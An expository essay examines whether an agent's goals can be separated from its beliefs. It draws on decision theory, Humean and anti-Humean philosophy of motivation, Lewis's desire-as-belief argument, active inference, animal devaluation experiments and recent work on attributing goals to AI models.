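# Can an agent's goals be cleanly separated from its beliefs about the world?

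## What separating goals from beliefs would mean

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers usually explain an agent's actions by attributing beliefs and goals to it. They count anything that chooses between actions as an agent, whether a person, an animal, a robot or a program. A belief represents how the world is, and it should change when evidence goes against it. A goal ranks outcomes and guides action towards those it ranks higher; philosophers often call it a "desire" and economists a "preference". Researchers disagree about whether beliefs and goals are two things or two descriptions of one thing. The disagreement matters in practice because engineers now try to give goals to machines whose inner workings were produced by training rather than designed.

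A woman who wants a coffee walks past an open café. She may dislike the place, or she may like it but think it is closed. Both explanations predict the same behavior, but the first attributes it to her goals and the second to her beliefs.

Decision theory, the study of how choices should fit with beliefs and values, represents each story with numbers. A probability between 0 and 1 measures how strongly she believes something. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes she likes better. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The standard theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility. If walking on has a utility of 0 for her, trying a locked door has a utility of −2, and getting a coffee at the café has a utility of *u*, then trying the door has an expected utility of *p*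 × *u* − (1 − *p*) × 2, where *p* is her probability that the café is open.

| Story | *p* | *u* | Expected utility of trying the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes the café | 0.9 | −1 | −1.1 |
| She thinks it is closed | 0.1 | 10 | −0.8 |
| She likes it and thinks it is open | 0.9 | 10 | 8.8 |

In the first two rows the total is below 0, so she walks on.

The numbers used to represent utilities are partly arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok's utility is 0.75, and if they are assigned 1 and 5, it is 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, because multiplying all the utilities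 by a positive number or adding a constant to them changes none of her choices. Nobody regards this freedom to choose a scale as a failure to find out what she wants.

### Evidence, surprise and the parts of a learning agent

A prior is the probability someone assigns before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability she assigns afterwards. Under the usual rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets it out, she reduces the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. Suppose the woman who thinks the café is closed notices that its lights are on. She thinks they are on nine times in ten when it is open and two times in ten when it is closed. That leaves "open and lit" with 0.09 and "closed and lit" with 0.18, and rescaling gives her a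 posterior of one third that it is open. Trying the door now has an expected utility of 2, so she tries it. The woman who dislikes the café sees the same lights, moves from 0.9 to about 0.98, and keeps walking. An observer can now tell which woman dislikes the café and which thought it was closed, which the walk alone did not show, but only if the observer is right about how each woman reads the lights. Someone who thinks cleaners leave the lights on all night would also walk past, even if she liked the café.

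In the technical sense, surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability a person assigned to what happened. If she assigned a probability of 0.1 to a door being open and then finds it open, her surprise is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If she had assigned 0.9, her surprise would be about 0.1. Surprise in this sense does not depend on whether she wanted the event to happen.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence extends this to a gap between two whole distributions. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome) × ln[P(outcome) / Q(outcome)]. This equals the average extra surprise from forecasting with Q when outcomes follow P. If the café opens on half of all days and she always gives "open" a probability of 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. With the two distributions swapped, it is about 0.37, so the order matters.

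A probability distribution can represent what an agent prefers as well as what it expects. A modeller can write down a distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes the agent prefers, then score a plan by how far its expected results diverge from that distribution. Active inference, a framework from neuroscience, does roughly this by writing preferences as prior probabilities. If the agent has a different distribution for what it expects, it still has separate goals and beliefs, written in a new notation. An agent with a single distribution that serves as both forecast and goal would be a real exception to the usual separation.

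Machine-learning researchers divide an agent differently. A policy is the rule or network that maps situations to actions. A world model predicts the consequences of events, including the agent's own actions. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the agent receives a number called a reward at each step, and a value function estimates the total reward to expect from a given situation onwards. A corridor that contains no reward can have a high value because it leads to one, so a value function combines the agent's goals with its predictions. A reward model is a learned function that scores outcomes or answers. Developers use it to train another model when they cannot write a formula for the score they want.

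### Four tests

People who ask whether goals and beliefs are "cleanly separated" may have any of four things in mind:

1. Uniqueness: only one division into beliefs and goals fits the agent's choices.
2. Storage: the beliefs and the goals sit in different parts of the agent.
3. Updating: evidence can change one and leave the other alone.
4. Content: one can state the goal without drawing on the agent's own picture of the world.

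A thermostat shows that a system can pass some of these tests of separation and fail others. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a very simple system that plausibly has something like both beliefs and goals, since it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees while aiming at 70. The sensor holds the belief-like state and the dial holds the goal-like state, and a change in the reading does not move the dial, so the thermostat passes on storage and updating. Now suppose it keeps a room at 65. It may have an accurate sensor and a dial set to 65, or a sensor that reads five degrees too high and a dial set to 70. It fails on uniqueness because its switching on and off fits both accounts equally well at every room temperature, although inspecting its parts would still show which account is true.

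A person's goals and beliefs are harder to inspect. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) showed 31 people a street map on which a walker eats at a doughnut shop although another branch is closer to his starting point, and asked them to explain his route. One wrote that the walker had not known about the closer branch, another that he might enjoy the further one more, and another that he had set out for a vegetarian café and given in to temptation on the way. The researchers also wrote a program that infers beliefs, preferences and biases together from a path. The program and the human judges agreed on the three best explanations, and both ranked false beliefs and preferences above temptation. One walk did not give either of them enough evidence to settle on a single explanation.

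More data helps only within the range of situations it covers. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI whose goal is known because it maximises a score the observer can see. It chooses between two treatments, A and B, and has learned exactly how each affects blood pressure and the score in the patients it has met. It then meets patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal world models fit everything observed so far. Under one, the expected score for these new patients is 0.2 with A and 0.8 with B. Under the other, it is 0.8 with A and 0.4 with B. An observer who knows the goal and has watched every past choice still cannot tell which model the AI holds, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

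With language models, the programs behind chatbots, an observer often doesn't know the goal either. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, treat beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two allows a fair guess at the third. Someone who watches an animal can assume that it wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and infer its beliefs from its actions. No such list of desires exists for language models, so the observer has only their actions to go on. Smith and colleagues add that there may sometimes be no precise fact about what an agent believes. For example, a man who says he left his keycard at home may have no settled belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

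A planner takes a world model and a goal and produces a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and a world model and tries to infer the goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) recover the world model from the policy and the goal. Their agent receives a goal as an input, and they assume only that its success rate stays within a fixed proportion of the best possible on a wide enough range of goals with several steps. They give it either-or goals and note which half it pursues, since its choice is evidence of which half it is more likely to achieve. If the agent always matches the best possible success rate on sequences of up to 51 sub-goals, their bound puts the error in the estimated probability of a fifty-fifty transition at 0.1 or less. They can learn nothing useful about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent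 that is optimal only at goals for the very next step.

The proof holds for any architecture, so the knowledge may be spread through the whole policy, with no component identifiable as the world model. Such an agent can do well on uniqueness, given its goal, but fail on storage.

Evidence from inside a network can be ambiguous too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a grid towards a goal square. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information off a network's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map showing the model's own position and the location of the goal square. That location is a fact about the grid, so a probe that finds it has found a belief, not what makes the model head for the square. In one variant, the grid contained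 a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. It may have had some pull towards keys, or it may have thought the key was necessary.

An agent can store its goals and beliefs separately and still update them together. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum examine active inference models that store beliefs in two tables of numbers, one for what the agent will observe in each state and one for how states follow each other, and preferred outcomes in a third. They imagine an agent that prefers to see red and explores a world that turns out to be entirely blue. Its beliefs change to fit that world, but its preference for red does not change. Then they consider a rule that makes the agent prefer whatever it has observed most often. In their illustration, a visitor to a village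 with one restaurant orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and ends up both expecting spaghetti and wanting it every night. Beliefs and preferences are still in separate tables, but the same evidence now changes both.

Belief-desire-intention programs, a long-standing software design, look like another case. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes these programs as representing beliefs and desires separately. But each program generates its desires afresh from its updated beliefs and current intentions, then filters out those that look unachievable, so evidence changes both. How much this matters depends on the kind of desire. The woman outside the café no longer wants to go in when she hears that the coffee machine is broken, but that doesn't mean she has stopped liking coffee. The updating test is fair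 only when applied to what an agent wants for its own sake. In these programs, that may be determined by the rule that generates desires, which new evidence need not change.

The content test detects a different kind of dependence. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) introduces LAGO, a planner that turns an ordinary-language instruction into a target state in its world model's latent space, the internal code the model uses to represent situations. The target is distinct from the model's predictions about what leads to what, but it is a string of numbers that has meaning only through that particular world model. After retraining, the same numbers might represent another situation or none. Richens and colleagues, by contrast, define a goal as a set of states and actions in the environment plus a time limit, such as "eventually reach state *s*", which an outsider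 can check without consulting the agent. LAGO gives up that outside check for better performance. It outperformed separate reward models that score images against text, even when those were used to plan with the true dynamics of the environment.

### Giving, checking and changing a goal

The distinction between goals and beliefs matters, according to Chalmers, because an AI system's believing that a war has broken out is very different from its having war as a goal. A tool that detects only the concept "war" inside the system cannot distinguish the two. Arghal and colleagues write that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

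Which kind of separation matters depends on the purpose. Specifying a goal for a machine requires that the goal keep its meaning when the machine receives it, because a goal stated in terms of the machine's own world model inherits that model's mistakes. Checking a goal by watching the machine's behaviour requires that only one account of its goals and beliefs fits what it does, or at least that the rival accounts are few enough to agree about the cases that matter. Inspecting the machine's internals doesn't require a single account if it has a separate store of goals that can be read. Changing a goal requires still more, since the edit must leave the beliefs intact and later evidence must not undo it.

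The edit also has to change the right thing. The owner of the thermostat with the faulty sensor can get the room to 70 degrees by turning the dial up to 75, but the room will heat to 75 once somebody repairs the sensor.

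## The case for two distinct kinds of state

The Humean view, named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume, is that beliefs and desires are distinct states, and that a belief does not move anyone to act without a desire. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume set out to prove that reason alone can never move the will and that it can never oppose a passion. He used "passion" for both desires and emotions.

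Hume first argues that reasoning alone cannot motivate action. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts and buy goods at market. If he cared about neither, he would have no use for the total. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another cannot matter to a person who is indifferent to both. Hume infers that if reason cannot motivate action by itself, it cannot oppose a passion either, and he concludes that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

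His second argument is that a passion, unlike a belief, is not a copy of anything, so it can't disagree with the facts. Anger can no more do so than thirst can, or being more than five feet tall. When people call a passion unreasonable, they are really objecting to a false belief that comes with it. For example, someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it when a friend convinces him that it isn't. So Hume accepted that evidence changes many desires, but only through another desire that it leaves unchanged, in this case the desire for good flavours. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu explicitly claims that reasoning can change a desire only if its premises include a desire.

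Two centuries later, the philosopher Donald Davidson gave the view its standard form as a theory of explanation in a 1963 essay, which opens *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He holds that anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. A man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping it will do so. Flipping it also alerts a prowler outside, but this desire and belief do not explain why he alerted the prowler, since he had no idea anyone was there. Davidson adds that the pro attitude and belief must cause the action, because a driver who has a reason to signal may still raise his arm only to wave to a friend.

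Davidson's "pro attitudes" include cravings and passing fancies as well as moral views and a sense of duty. He gives the example of a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never once thinks it worth doing, which suggests that wanting is not a kind of believing. But the category is wide enough to include the thought "this is my duty", which looks a lot like a belief. Davidson's scheme leaves open whether a single state could sometimes be both a pro attitude and a belief.

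### Why one state does not seem to be enough

The essay *Moral Motivation* gives a simple example of why explanations of action need both beliefs and desires. Two people at a railway station believe that the airport train is about to leave. One wants to get to the airport and boards, and the other wants to avoid the airport and stays on the platform. Their beliefs alone cannot explain why they act differently. Two other travellers both want to get to the airport, but they act differently because one mistakes the train for an express to another city. Their desires alone cannot explain this difference.

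Junker and colleagues quote the American philosopher David Lewis's claim that "any values can go with any credences", where a credence is a degree of belief. They also report an argument that representing the two separately is more compact. An agent that represents how likely and how valuable each result is can compare actions directly, whereas an agent with only predictions would need a long list of the conditions under which it will take each action. For example, a courier with the same ten possible errands in each of ten cities can store ten maps and ten errands and work out the routes, or store a hundred routes.

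These arguments show that an explanation needs two quantities that can vary independently, but not that the agent stores them separately. The courier with a hundred memorised routes behaves exactly like the one with maps on those errands.

Direction of fit is meant to explain how desires and beliefs differ in kind. The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A shopper carries a list round a supermarket, and a detective follows, writing down what goes into the basket. If butter is on either list but margarine is in the basket, the shopper should change what is in the basket, while the detective should change the list. A desire is like the shopper's list, and a belief is like the detective's.

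The philosopher Michael Smith based an argument on the metaphor in 1987, and *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism* (Bromwich, 2009) sets out his reasoning before attacking it. Smith distinguishes beliefs from desires by how they respond to the perception that something is not so. When someone sees that a door is open, her belief that it is shut tends to disappear, while a desire that it be shut tends to persist and disposes her to shut it. He argues that anyone moved by a reason has a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world should be changed to match. Only desires are states of that kind, so every motivating reason includes a desire.

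Smith's definition rests on what the states tend to do, which leaves it open to counterexamples. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, points out that desires can also vanish when people find that they cannot satisfy them, as happens to those who adapt to deprivation. A Humean can instead define the states by what ought to happen. An unemployed man corrects a mistake if he stops believing that he has a job, but not if he stops wanting one. This version is less open to counterexamples, but it describes a standard for judging the states rather than a mechanism that a scientist could look for in a brain or a machine.

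### A single state that represents and motivates

Anti-Humeans reply that some beliefs motivate on their own. Their best examples are evaluative beliefs. The belief that one ought to board a train favors boarding, unlike the belief that the train is leaving. A kind person who sees a stranger fall in the street goes to help, and she need not feel a prior urge, like hunger, that the sight then directs. Philosophers coined the word "besire" for a single state that both represents something as good or right and moves the agent to act.

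Lewis discussed such a case in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted in 1999). A philosophy department must choose between Neiss, your affable old friend, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that appointing him would be better overall, although you would much rather have Neiss as a colleague. Lewis answers that desires can be warm or cold. The desire to hire the best candidate is a cold one, which brings no glow of anticipation but is still a desire. Hume had said much the same about "calm" passions such as benevolence, which people mistake for reason because they produce so little feeling.

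If a Humean calls anything that moves a person a desire, the Humean view becomes true by definition. The claim that belief and motivation are distinct has content only if one can occur without the other. Smith thought this plainly happens in depression, arguing that people can keep their whole evaluative outlook but lose the motivation that used to accompany it. Bromwich objects that he asserts this without showing it. Clinical studies find that depression disturbs thinking as well as drive, so a depressed person who says "I ought to phone her" may not believe it as she once did. *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression* also denies that such cases support the Humean view, because the general assumption they require has consequences for desires as well as moral judgements.

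Smith also objected that a besire is incoherent. If one state were both a belief and a desire that the door be shut, seeing an open door would tend both to destroy it and to preserve it. Bromwich has a good reply, that the two roles can have different contents. A decisive argument would remove the belief that adultery is wrong, but until then the belief can dispose its holder to be faithful without contradiction. Such a state would completely fail the updating test, since any evidence that removed the belief would also remove the motive.

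Bromwich goes further and argues that all beliefs motivate. On this view, someone doesn't really believe that the flatback turtle is endangered if they never say so, infer anything from it or feel surprise when a reliable article denies it. This is plausible, but it supports Hume more than it undermines him. As Bromwich allows, a belief disposes people to act as if its content were true, not to make it true. A conservationist and a dealer in rare shells may both act as if the turtle were endangered, one by guarding the nests and the other by buying early, so something besides the belief has to account for the difference.

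### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

In Leonard Savage's decision theory, set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), probabilities attach to states of the world, such as the café being open, and utilities attach to consequences, such as getting a coffee. An act pairs each state with a consequence. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, those preferences determine one probability function and, up to a choice of scale, one utility function. This result depends on the assumption that a consequence is worth the same in every state.

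Richard Jeffrey's later version, which Lewis used, assigns both probability and desirability to propositions, which makes the division less tidy. The desirability of "I go to the café" depends on beliefs, because it is an average over the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each is if I go. Bradley and List (2009) observe in *Desire-as-belief revisited* that only the desirability of a completely specified possible world does not depend on beliefs.

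Lewis asked whether the separate value function is necessary. The strength of a rational agent's desire for something might just be her degree of belief that it would be good, a thesis he called Desire as Belief. In symbols, V(A) = P(A°), where V is desirability, P is probability, A is any proposition and A° is the proposition that it would be good if A were true. He combined this thesis with invariance, the condition that learning A is true does not change how much the agent values A. *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted in 1999) contains his simpler proof that the two cannot both remain true through ordinary learning.

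If the thesis holds both before and after the agent learns A, then invariance implies P(A° | A) = P(A°). In other words, learning that A is true does not change her probability that A is good. This equality may hold at first, but it can fail after she updates by conditionalisation, the usual rule for updating on evidence. Suppose that A is "the library will open on Sundays", and that a resident gives each of the four combinations in the table a probability of 0.25. A reliable insider then tells her that the council will not do anything good with the library's Sunday hours. This excludes the first row, and she scales up the probabilities of the other three.

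| Possibility | At first | After the tip | After news that it will open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens, and that would be good | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Opens, and that would not be good | 0.25 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Stays shut, but opening would be good | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Stays shut, and opening would not be good | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Probability that opening would be good | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0 |

Under Desire as Belief, the strength of her desire for Sunday opening is 1/3 after the tip. When the council announces that the library will open, the strength falls to 0, which violates invariance. Lewis was unwilling to give up conditionalisation, so he rejected Desire as Belief.

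Bradley and List reply, as many readers will think, that the resident has done nothing wrong. Given the tip, news of the opening is evidence that the opening is bad, so she ought to value it less. They show that Desire as Belief and invariance are consistent if facts and values are uncorrelated in a person's mind, and remain so however many plain facts she learns. If facts and values are correlated, invariance is unreasonable. Lewis had defended invariance by noting that a fully specified world already settles what is good in it, so a person can value that world without consulting her opinions about goodness. Bradley and List answer that her evaluation of such worlds may depend on what she expects to be true.

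Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2016), show that Invariance also conflicts with Jeffrey's theory, where desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Suppose a lottery ticket has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If no news counts as 0, news of a win might be worth 9 and news of a loss −1, because 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. If the chance of winning rises to nine in ten and the gap between winning and losing stays at 10, news of a win is worth 1 and news of a loss −9. Once the win is certain, news of it is worth 0. So in general, contrary to Invariance, a proposition's desirability changes with its probability.

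Even without invariance, Bradley and Stefánsson refute every version of the thesis with only two levels of goodness, including the simplest. The remaining version is closer to Broome's (1991) proposal in *Desire, belief and expectation* that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. They find this consistent with decision theory as long as the content of a claim like "A is good to degree 3" can vary with the agent's state of mind.

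Other repairs have the same result. In *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004), Hájek and Pettit note that Lewis's proofs hold A° fixed while the agent's probabilities change. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind, A° can change with those probabilities, and the proofs don't apply. Lewis foresaw this move and thought it too easy, since for any number V(A) between 0 and 1 one can usually find some proposition with that probability. Hájek and Pettit reply that several established ethical theories treat "good" or "right" as relative to the agent in this way, so the move need not be a trick.

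Huw Price suggested matching desire to a conditional belief, V(A) = P(A° | A). The resident would then lose her desire as soon as she heard the tip, and the announcement would change nothing. In Campbell's reconstruction (2017, *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*), Lewis answered that Price's formula reduces to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is a single good that all rational agents share. The reduced formula is anti-Humean, but it implies that rational agents with the same priors and evidence must want the same things. Campbell rejects the reduction because G could differ from one agent to another. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that one could instead adopt a causal version of decision theory or reply that the proof concerns only impossibly ideal agents.

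Lewis's result leaves two options for anyone who wants to read desires off beliefs about the good, so it doesn't prove that desires are not beliefs. They must either let the content of those beliefs shift with the agent's own attitudes or accept that learning a fact can change its value. On the first option, some of the differences between agents that the utility function used to represent reappear in the meaning of "good". Bradley and Stefánsson add that a version of the thesis could be true without threatening the Humean view, because the thesis is a claim about what rationality requires. Smith himself allowed that reason might require people with certain beliefs to have certain desires. Their beliefs and desires could still be separate states, but evidence about what is good should change both.

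### Building the division into a machine

In the simplest form of model-based reinforcement learning, engineers give an agent a world model, a separate reward function that scores results, and a planner that searches for the action with the highest expected score. A warehouse robot's model might give the left aisle a 0.9 chance of leading to the charger and the right aisle a 0.8 chance of leading to the parcels. If reaching the charger scores 10 and reaching the parcels scores 4, left is worth 9 and right 3.2, so the robot goes left. Once its battery is full, an engineer can make it go right by setting the charger's score to 0, without changing the model. With the original scores, the robot would also go right if a fallen shelf cut the left aisle's chance to 0.1, because left would then be worth only 1.

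A machine of this kind passes the storage and updating tests because its designers built it to. Its existence proves that separated agents are possible, but not that agents in general are like this. The division is also less clear when the agent must learn its reward function from experience. A learned reward function predicts the reward the agent will receive, and the agent should revise it when the prediction fails, as it would a belief. The goal is then whatever makes the agent seek high predicted reward.

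### What the orthogonality thesis needs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on this kind of separation in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. If the thesis is right, a machine won't necessarily become benevolent just by becoming more intelligent.

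The orthogonality thesis requires less separation between goals and beliefs than people often suppose. It is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't require that any particular agent store its goals apart from its beliefs, or that an observer be able to tell them apart. Bostrom pointed out that it doesn't require the Humean view either. Even if some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, the thesis still holds if a strong enough standing desire can outweigh them, or if a highly intelligent agent need never form them. Something like the formula that Lewis extracted from Price would refute the thesis, if G were something that every agent skilled at prediction and planning was bound to discover and pursue.

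The words "more or less" are needed because an agent cannot want what it cannot represent. A nematode with 302 neurons can avoid heat but cannot want a promotion, and some goals will be too complex for any agent smaller than its environment to represent. So goals depend on beliefs for their content, as the content test would show, even if intelligence does not determine which of the available goals an agent has. The thesis also does not address which combinations of intelligence and goals evolution or training tends to produce.

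### Rats, devalued food and a sudden taste for salt

Experimenters can change how much an animal values an outcome without giving it new experience of how to obtain that outcome. In outcome devaluation, a method that Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues developed, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then take the lever away and make the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by following the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, they return the lever but deliver no food, so the rat cannot learn during the test that pressing now brings unattractive food. If it presses less than rats whose food kept its value, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with the food's new value.

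Christopher Adams found in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982) that whether rats stop working for food they have come to dislike depends on how much practice they have had. Rats that had earned sugar pellets with 100 presses cut back after the pellets were paired with illness. Rats that had made 500 presses also acquired an aversion to the pellets, but went on pressing about as much as rats whose pellets were still good. Psychologists call the overtrained behaviour a habit. The rat still knows that pressing produces pellets and still dislikes them, but neither the knowledge nor the dislike controls its pressing. The effect is harder to produce in people. De Wit and colleagues (2018) tried to induce habits by overtraining in five experiments and failed each time.

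When illness devalues the pellets, the rat may have learned only that they make it sick, with its aversion to sickness unchanged. This would resemble Hume's fruit example, where new evidence changes a derived desire. Changes in bodily need avoid that difficulty, since a full stomach is not evidence about pellets. But Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues reported in *Motivational Control after Extended Instrumental Training* (1995) that reducing rats' hunger did not by itself reduce their lever pressing. Pressing fell only in rats that had already eaten the pellets while not hungry, and after longer training even that experience made no difference. Rats seem to have to find out what a food is worth to them in a new state before the new value affects what they do to get it.

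Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge found that a new bodily need can change what rats pursue without further learning. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), a metal lever slid into the cage just before a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about 9% salt, more than twice as salty as the sea. A different lever came before sugar water. The rats learned to shrink from the salt lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that drained their bodies of sodium, a state they had never been in before, and showed them the salt lever again without any salt water. The rats immediately approached the lever, sniffed it and gnawed at it, although they had only ever found the salt water disgusting.

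A value stored from past experience cannot explain why the rats gnawed the lever, because every past experience of the salt had been bad. The rats must have remembered what the lever predicted and immediately combined it with what their bodies now needed. This is good evidence of separation on the updating test, because what the rats wanted reversed while what they had learned about the lever stayed the same. It is weaker evidence of separate storage. Robinson and Berridge found raised activity in several of the brain's motivational areas, but an active area is not necessarily a store of goals. The result helps on uniqueness only because the experimenters had controlled both the rats' history and their sodium. An observer who saw only a rat gnawing a lever could as easily have supposed that it expected sugar.

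## The case for treating goals as predictions

An animal that stays alive keeps returning to a small range of states. A healthy person's temperature stays close to 37 degrees, and a fish stays in water. Anyone who knows what kind of animal it is can give those states a high probability and all others a low one, so an animal that survives avoids surprise, in the technical sense of improbable states. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, based his theory, the free energy principle, on this observation. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask what things must do if they exist, whereas many theories in biology explain what things must do in order to exist. They answer, roughly, that things that exist must behave as if they were predicting their surroundings and keeping surprise low.

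Predictive processing is a family of theories on which the brain works by predicting its input and reducing the error. Several defenders of these theories conclude that goals are a kind of prediction. On this view, a person's desire to be warm is her expectation of being warm. Her brain predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees, and she puts on a coat when the prediction fails.

### From surprise to free energy

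An animal cannot work out directly how surprising a sensation is, because it would have to consider every hidden cause that might have produced it. It can keep a working guess about the causes, in the form of a probability distribution, and measure how well that guess accounts for the sensation. Variational free energy is such a measure. Let *o* be the observation, *s* its hidden cause, *p* the animal's model of the world and *q* its working guess. Then

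F = −ln p(*o*) + KL[q(*s*) ‖ p(*s* | *o*)]

Here −ln p(*o*) is the surprise, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the guess and the exact posterior. This divergence is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise, and an animal that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low.

This formula still contains the surprise, which the animal cannot calculate. But F also equals KL[q(*s*) ‖ p(*s*)] minus the average of ln p(*o* | *s*) under the guess, which depends only on things the animal has: its guess, its prior and its model of how causes produce sensations. Researchers call the divergence term *complexity*, since it measures how far the guess has moved from the prior, and the average term *accuracy*, since it measures how well the guess predicts the observation.

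The woman who thought the café was closed gave "open" a prior of 0.1 and then saw that the lights were on. Under her model, lit windows had a probability of 0.27, so her surprise was −ln 0.27, or 1.31. If she ignores the lights and keeps her guess at 0.1, her free energy is 1.46. As she revises her guess toward the posterior of one third, her free energy falls to 1.31. In this theory, perception is that kind of revision. It cannot lower her free energy any further, because changing her guess does not change what she saw.

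If she could reach in and switch off the lights, her surprise would fall further, to 0.31, because her model gave dark windows a probability of 0.73. An agent can therefore reduce the same prediction error either by revising its beliefs or by changing the world. Friston calls this framework active inference. Nobody turns off lights to confirm a guess that a café is closed, but people do put on coats when they are colder than 37 degrees, so the theory must explain which predictions people act on and which they revise.

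Bodily movement is the easiest case. As Junker and colleagues describe it, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm while the arm is still hanging down. This produces a prediction error, and reflexes contract the muscles until the sensations match the prediction. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, adds that the brain must briefly turn down the signals from the resting limb, because they would otherwise correct the prediction before the limb moved.

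### One kind of state in place of two

The philosopher Andy Clark extends this account from movements to desires. In *Beyond desire?* (2019), he describes desires as webs of prior beliefs that shape the brain's predictions, and holds that a single construct plays the roles of both belief and desire. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) write in *Controlled Optimism*, a reply to critics, that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

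Van de Cruys and his co-authors make their best argument when they discuss where goals come from. A traditional psychologist might say that people give to charity because they want to act charitably, which is close to repeating the question. Decision theory doesn't explain the goal either, since it takes the utility function as given. Van de Cruys and his co-authors want to explain goals with the same Bayesian learning that explains beliefs. Some predictions about the body are innate, others grow stronger as a person repeats an action, and others come from parents and friends. Evidence can also weaken a goal. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz lowers her expectations when she discovers that she is not very good at maths. They describe this as a goal turning into something more like a belief.

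A Humean would say instead that the child believed she was good at maths, learned that she wasn't, and may still want to be good at it as much as ever. The example favours neither description. But it is fair to ask for an explanation of goals, and a Humean who treats desires as basic has not given one.

Van de Cruys and colleagues use precision, the confidence that the brain gives to a prediction or a signal, to explain when people act and when they change their minds. Suppose that a body predicts a temperature of 37 degrees and senses 35. A standard Bayesian estimate averages the two figures, weighted by their precisions. If the prediction has a precision of 4 and the signal a precision of 1, the estimate is 36.6. The prediction has hardly moved, so shivering or a coat has to close most of the gap. With the precisions swapped, the estimate is 35.4, so the brain has mostly accepted that the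 body is cold. The same prediction can therefore behave like a goal or a belief to any degree, depending on the precisions. On this account, the brain keeps adjusting the direction of fit. In a hunger striker, for instance, political expectations have temporarily gained more precision than the expectation of a full stomach.

This proposal is elegant, and placebo experiments support part of it. Van de Cruys and his co-authors cite studies in which confident expectations of pain relief altered responses as far down as the spinal cord, and in which the effect varied with how much confidence the experimenters had induced. These studies show that expectations can change the body, but they don't show that wanting is a form of expecting. The subjects presumably all wanted relief, and the experimenters varied only the subjects' expectations.

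A patient can badly want a cure that she thinks is very unlikely. If precision measures the strength of her desire, she predicts the cure with great confidence, but if it measures confidence in the ordinary sense, she hardly predicts it. A defender can answer that her brain holds a confident prediction at one level and a doubtful one at another. This answer is coherent, but it describes two states, one that guides her efforts and another that tracks her chances of being cured.

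Junker and colleagues similarly object that if the precisions change to suit the agent's current needs, something must determine those needs, and the account has implicitly reintroduced desire. Van de Cruys and colleagues had already suggested, in answer to earlier critics, that expectations about when to act and when to revise are themselves part of the brain's model. That may be right, but they do not show how such expectations would arise from Bayesian learning alone.

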